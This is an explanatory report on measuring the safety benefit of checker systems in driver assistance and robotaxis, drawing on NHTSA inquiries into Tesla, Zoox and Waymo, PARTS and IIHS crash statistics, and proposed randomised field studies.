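Tesla tells customers that FSD needs active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. On that view, the driver should watch the road whether or not the visibility detector gives an alert, and should brake for a stopped truck if the car doesn't. Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes.

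Some of Tesla's public statements weaken the first argument. NHTSA lists posts such as one claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is a reply from Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, to someone who had written that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over in fog. The agency also writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

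The claim about glare is easier to test. Tesla could run the old and new software on recordings from the nine crashes and publish when each version first gave an alert in each crash. That test would not address fog and dust, which block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked how far the method reduces the problem, which hardware supports it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. The agency has also asked for the background to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

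Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about reducing false detections to 23 September, because Tesla needed more time to compile the supporting studies. Answers without an extension were still due on 12 August. The extension notice covers only deadlines, so it doesn't show whether Tesla met them or how it answered. The investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not decided whether the detector was defective. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its reply confidential, so the public version may omit the figures that an outside evaluator needs most.

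### Zoox and the smoke

A recall can leave even the first question partly unanswered. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that on 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Firefighters had not closed off the area with cones. The robotaxi drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote Zoox employee then guided it out. Zoox's investigation found no injuries.

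Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its robotaxis on public roads. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in some situations, particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox investigated the root cause for about two weeks but left the cause field blank in both its first report to NHTSA on 8 July and its update on 16 July.

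The description of the remedy is almost as vague. As a temporary measure, Zoox strengthened its existing procedures for keeping robotaxis away from active fires. On 15 July it released new software, which it says improves an "existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke. So the robotaxi already had some way of detecting smoke, but it's unclear whether this was part of the perception model or a separate checker. It's also unclear whether the robotaxi missed the smoke entirely, detected it too late, or detected it but didn't respond suitably.

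Zoox doesn't identify what made the robotaxi brake and steer away. The perception model may have detected an obstacle once the car was close enough, or the parallel collision avoidance system that Zoox mentions in its job notice may have triggered the response. If it was the collision avoidance system, the incident would be both a failure to recognise smoke and a successful intervention by a checker. Without knowing the trigger, an evaluator can't count the incident for or against either component.

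Recall reports can include this kind of detail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explained that a stopped or very slow robotaxi could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving again. Zoox also said that a separate, parallel system detects impacts and alerts the remote team. That system can't prevent the first impact, but it could help prevent a second injury like the one in the Cruise crash.

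Zoox says the smoke incident is the only one of its kind it has experienced, but doesn't explain how it searched for others. If it searched for sudden braking near fires, for example, it would have missed robotaxis that drove through thinner smoke without reacting. Reuters reported in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) that the top US road safety official had raised a wider concern a week earlier, warning of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services.

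### Why crash files rarely show a save

Companies report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, and seven of the nine Tesla cases have report numbers from that system. If a checker warns a driver in fog and the driver stops in time, there is no crash to report. Investigators therefore mostly see cases in which the checker was absent, failed or reacted too late.

This makes good and bad checkers hard to tell apart from crash files alone. Suppose two fleets each meet 100 hazards that would end in a collision without a checker. The first fleet's checker prevents 90 of these collisions and the second's prevents 10. The first fleet then produces 10 crash files and the second produces 90, and every file records a crash that the checker failed to prevent. An investigator who has only the first fleet's 10 files can't tell whether its checker prevented 90 other collisions or none.

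Some crash files contain evidence that the checker partly succeeded. A checker that reduces the impact speed from 60 to 30 km/h may save a life, but the crash still counts as a failure if the checker is judged only by whether a collision occurred. Investigators can estimate the benefit from the speeds at the alarm and at impact, provided they also work out how the car or driver would have braked without the alarm.

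Many failures are also missing from the files. In a letter about Tesla's crash data, Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that automatically reports to the company. Tesla's data may therefore leave out some of the worst crashes.

Even when a report exists, the public version may omit the cause. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla blacked out the reasons in the public reports, so a reader can't tell whether the cars stopped for a ghost object, after an alarm from a checker, or because of an unrelated fault.

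In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem of redacted records for three further deaths. We can't infer from a system being engaged that its perception failed, let alone what a checker did.

To count the crashes a checker prevented, a developer has to keep records of alarms that weren't followed by a crash. It can then reconstruct the scene just before each alarm and simulate what would have happened without the alarm. Volvo did the reverse for the Tempe crash, simulating what would have happened with its automatic braking on. The simulation should vary how other road users move and how the driver reacts, because many drivers would have braked without the alarm.

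Without this step, a count of correct alarms can greatly exaggerate the benefit. If a visibility detector gives 1,000 alerts in real fog, all 1,000 are true positives, but perhaps only two of those drives would have ended in a collision without the alert. NHTSA asks Tesla how much it expected each change to the detector to reduce the crash rate and how much the rate then fell, if at all. Those figures are closer to the actual benefit.

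A buyer can require the necessary records in the contract. The supplier should save at least the 15 seconds before every alarm, hard stop and crash, including the object list, the checker's output, the fallback's response and the driver's actions, all timestamped by the same clock. The records should also show when the checker was off or when other software overrode it. The supplier also needs to save random stretches of ordinary driving and have people look for hazards that both the perception model and the checker missed, because some failures lead to neither an alarm nor a crash.

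## Comparing crash rates and false stops in service

Crash files leave out the drives in which a checker prevented a crash. Crash statistics can reflect those drives if researchers can compare vehicles that have the checker with similar vehicles that don't. This is possible for automatic emergency braking because manufacturers sold many models both with and without it. Emergency braking has more field data than any other checker, although it usually monitors a human driver.

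### Half as many rear-end crashes

In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), car manufacturers pool data with the US government. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states, and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

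The researchers didn't know how far each car had driven, so they used one kind of crash to stand in for distance. Emergency braking should reduce the number of times a car hits the vehicle ahead (S), but shouldn't change how often other drivers hit it from behind (C). With 1 for cars that have the system and 0 for cars that don't,

effectiveness = 1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and other drivers hit them from behind 1,000 times. If cars with the system hit the vehicle ahead 500 times and are also hit from behind 1,000 times, the system is 50% effective. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

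| Crash type | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| – with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| – with serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| – with serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

The last two rows cover systems that can also detect pedestrians. The effect on rear-end crashes grew from 45.5% in cars from 2015–17 to 51.6% in cars from 2021–23, and it was weaker in the dark and in bad weather.

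The narrow intervals account only for random variation. PARTS's data showed whether a car had left the factory with emergency braking, but not whether the driver had switched it off. Including cars with the system switched off would make it look less effective than it is. By 2020, so few new cars lacked the system that PARTS had to estimate how cars without it would have performed by extending a trend from older cars.

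The stand-in for distance can also make a system look more effective when it causes crashes. If a system brakes needlessly and the driver behind runs into the car, the method counts the crash as evidence of more driving. If needless braking adds 50 such crashes to the 1,000 in the example, the calculated effectiveness rises from 50% to 52.4%. PARTS cites a separate analysis using actual mileage in support of its method, and the error is probably small for emergency braking, which intervenes rarely. It could be much larger for a checker that brakes every few hours.

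Insurance claims show smaller reductions. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a comparison of equipment on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute. The simplest package with emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13% and claims for injuries to other people by 9%, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. These figures are consistent with PARTS because the claims cover crashes of every kind. If a quarter of the claims came from hitting the vehicle ahead, halving those would reduce the total by about 12%.

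### Pedestrians and darkness

The results for pedestrians vary more. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with pedestrian detection, three times the effect PARTS found, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The underlying study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, examined models on which the system was optional, using both crashes per insured vehicle year and a method like that of PARTS. Two earlier studies, of General Motors and Toyota cars, found reductions of 14% and 16%, neither statistically significant, according to IIHS (2022).

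The studies cover different makes and years, so the gap between 8.5% and 27% may partly reflect real differences between the systems. But people who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, and adjusting for age or location doesn't fully correct for that.

Field data also lag behind the technology because crash statistics still come largely from older cars. In track tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided a dummy pedestrian at night 60% of the time in 2025 but never in 2019, as Carey reports in *AAA*. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) describes cases in which high-visibility clothing made even newer systems less likely to detect the dummy.

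### A human driver makes different mistakes

The 49% figure is for emergency braking paired with human drivers, who often crash because they are looking elsewhere. Driver distraction doesn't affect a robotaxi's radar or cameras, so a similar brake would not necessarily prevent half of its rear-end crashes.

Perception models don't get distracted as human drivers do, so a larger share of their crashes may happen in glare or fog. The brake's own sensors can also fail in those conditions, and it would then prevent a smaller share of crashes. But a lidar-based brake backing up a camera-based model might prevent much more than 49%. Field data from human drivers can't show which would happen.

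### Needless braking in 695,000 Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 that slowed sharply for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the closing date. The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla 25,731. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or about 37 complaints for every 1,000 cars, though one car can account for several.

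Drivers typically reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Complaints fell after software updates in early 2022, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that this didn't mean it had found there was no defect.

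NHTSA calls the defect in this inquiry "separate and distinct" from emergency braking, though the inquiry is often taken as evidence about it. The braking came from the driver-assistance system itself, including adaptive cruise control, and some of it coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The complaints are therefore about needless braking of the kind that ghost objects can cause, and they are not evidence about a checker's false alarms. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), an inquiry that did concern a checker, closed with a list of 69 complaints.

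Neither set of complaints gives a rate of false stops. Owners complain more when a problem is in the news, and NHTSA notes that complaints about the Teslas rose and fell with recalls and press reports. The absence of collisions also depended partly on the drivers. When a car loses 32 km/h over three seconds, a car behind that holds its speed gets about 13 metres closer. If both were travelling at 110 km/h with a one-second gap, 17 metres remain and the cars are closing at 32 km/h, so one of the drivers has less than two seconds to react. The Tesla drivers could press the accelerator, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that.

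### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
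| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. Waymo takes the human rates from police records, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. For the first row, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would still be about 2.6, nearly four times Waymo's. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison is available. It is reporting on itself, but it uses legally required crash reports and lists them so that others can repeat the analysis.

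For someone judging a checker, the trouble is that the rates describe the whole car. If λ is the crash rate the car would have without its checker, c the share of those crashes the checker prevents and h the rate of crashes it causes, then

observed rate = λ(1 − c) + h

A car with λ = 0.70 and a checker that prevents 4% of crashes has the same crash rate, 0.67, as a car with λ = 6.7 and a checker that prevents 90%, if neither checker causes any crashes. Waymo calls its validation layer non-negotiable, so it presumably has no group of driverless cars without the layer to compare. The crash tables also don't show how often the layer intervened.

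The row for front-to-rear crashes is relevant to needless stops. Injury crashes of this type were only 48% below the human benchmark (88 against an expected 169), compared with 96% below at intersections and 93% below for crashes with pedestrians. The front-to-rear category includes both robotaxis hitting the car ahead and other drivers hitting robotaxis. Even a robotaxi that never ran into anyone would still sometimes be hit from behind, whether or not it had a good reason to brake. Separating the two kinds of crash, and checking why the robotaxi braked in the second, would give a first estimate of h.

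A change to Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a car through a car park without anyone in it, comes closer to a comparison with and without a checker. From January 2025 to April 2026, NHTSA investigated low-speed collisions involving the feature (NHTSA, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts*, 2026). *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a post by the parts seller TParts, counts 159 incidents without injuries and says that an update in November 2025 added a second, independent network for detecting objects. If that is right, Tesla could compare collisions per session before and after the update. It would have to allow for earlier updates, such as one that improved the detection of moving gates, because cars may have received them at different times.

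### Waymo's school-bus recall

Investigators in a recall inquiry judge a repair by how the vehicles perform afterward. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, and that December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, then drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August 2025 had made this error more likely by changing how the cars predicted what others would do. On this account, perception was not the cause, so a checker that compared object lists would not have detected the error, but one that tested the planned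 movement against a simple rule, such as never passing an extended stop arm, could have held the car in place.

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

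Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's fix, but whether that reflects badly on the fix depends on how far the cars drove before and after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, or roughly 18 million miles in total. Over the 50 weeks after the fix, the weekly distance grew to more than four million miles, by Waymo's count, so the cars probably drove more than 150 million miles in that period. If the fix had reduced incidents per mile by three quarters, about two thirds of all incidents would still have come after it, or somewhat fewer allowing for school holidays. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential,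 so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The rate should in any case be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus, and Waymo could count those encounters from its recordings.

On the other hand, a repair for a known software fault should remove that fault almost completely, so a 75% reduction would be a poor result. The later incidents therefore need to be sorted by cause. In one, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, the car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software was right to stop the car and request help, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer, an error the November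 fix was not designed to prevent.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Before the fix it knew of 12 in about seven weeks, so this suggests a real improvement, unless the authorities became less likely to issue them. But incidents continued into January, so the improvement may have come from a later update or better instructions for remote workers rather than from the November software.

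### Robots at work

The same arithmetic applies to factory and warehouse robots with safety-rated scanners. A site needs to record injuries, protective stops and the hours that robots spend near people. A warehouse running 100 robots for 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, accumulates 400,000 robot-hours. If nobody is injured in that year, the operator can be 95% confident only that the injury rate is below about one per 133,000 robot-hours, or three a year at that site. A year without injuries at one warehouse is therefore weak evidence that its scanners work, and operators would have to pool data from many sites.

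Needless stops are far easier to measure than crash rates. If each robot makes one an hour, the site records 1,600 a day, and a week of logs with some video is enough to find out what triggers them. A manager who sees these delays every day, but almost never sees the protective fields prevent a collision, may make the fields too small.

### A field study that could isolate the checker

A developer could measure the checker's effect by choosing at random, each week, which cars run with it. Both groups would then drive in the same cities and weather with otherwise identical software. Developers should not switch off a working safety layer in driverless cars on public roads, but they can randomize the rollout of a new version that they believe is at least as safe as the old one. They have to install the new version on some cars first anyway, and they can choose those cars at random. This measures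 the benefit of the new version over the old one.

The size of such a study depends on how often crashes happen. For two groups that drive the same distance, the number of crashes needed in the group with the old version is about

n = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

where r is the crash rate with the new version divided by the rate with the old. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the new version halves the rate, n is 49. The table uses Waymo's published rates and four million miles a week for the whole fleet, and supposes that the checker can influence only a quarter of injury crashes, because other drivers cause most of the rest.

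| What the study counts | Crashes per million miles, old version | Effect of the new version | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 0.67 | halves the quarter it can influence, −12.5% overall | 2.8 billion | 13 years |
| Only injury crashes it can influence | 0.17 | −50% | 590 million | 3 years |
| All serious or fatal crashes | 0.01 | −50% | over 9 billion | over 40 years |

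The first two rows describe the same checker with the same benefit, but counting only the relevant crashes shortens the study by ten years because the others add noise. The developer has to define "relevant" before the study starts, and the people who classify the crashes shouldn't know which version each car was running. The definition must also include crashes a checker might cause, especially those in which another driver hits the car from behind. The study should divide crash counts by miles driven, because using rear-end hits as a proxy for distance would hide any increase in them.

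Comparing false-stop rates takes far less time than comparing crash rates. If one false stop occurs every 1,000 miles, each group records about 2,000 in a week, enough to detect a 10% difference.

Three years is still a long time for software that changes every month. A faster method is to compare what happens after each alarm. Both groups of cars run the new version, but in one group its alarms are silent, meaning that they are only recorded and the car still responds to the old version. The recordings show what happened after each alarm the car didn't respond to. If 10,000 silent alarms are followed by 30 collisions and 10,000 active ones by 8, the net benefit is 22 fewer collisions per 10,000 alarms. This method is faster because it leaves out all the driving in which the new version raised no alarm, but cars in the silent group may still crash after ignoring a correct one. The developer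 would therefore need to test the new version in simulation first, and agree in advance on the number of collisions at which the silent group starts responding to the new version's alarms.

A developer could measure the benefit of having a checker at all by using test cars with trained drivers, who can intervene while the checker is prevented from acting. The test car in the Tempe crash had only one driver, who was not paying attention, so this test would require two people in each car or close monitoring of the driver.

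An operator that refuses to randomise can still learn from its logs. Suppose a checker brakes when its risk score reaches 0.80. Situations that scored 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the car braked only in the second. Comparing near misses and rear-end collisions just below and just above the threshold shows the effect of the weakest alarms. If they cause more harm than they prevent, the threshold is too low. The method can't measure the effect of alarms at 0.99, which probably prevent most of the collisions that braking avoids.

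An independent third party could run such a study, following the model of PARTS. In PARTS, nine competing manufacturers gave their equipment records to MITRE, an independent research organisation, which analysed them and published results without identifying individual makes. Robotaxi operators could pool alarm logs and mileage in the same way, but there are so few operators that it would be hard to hide whose checker did worst.
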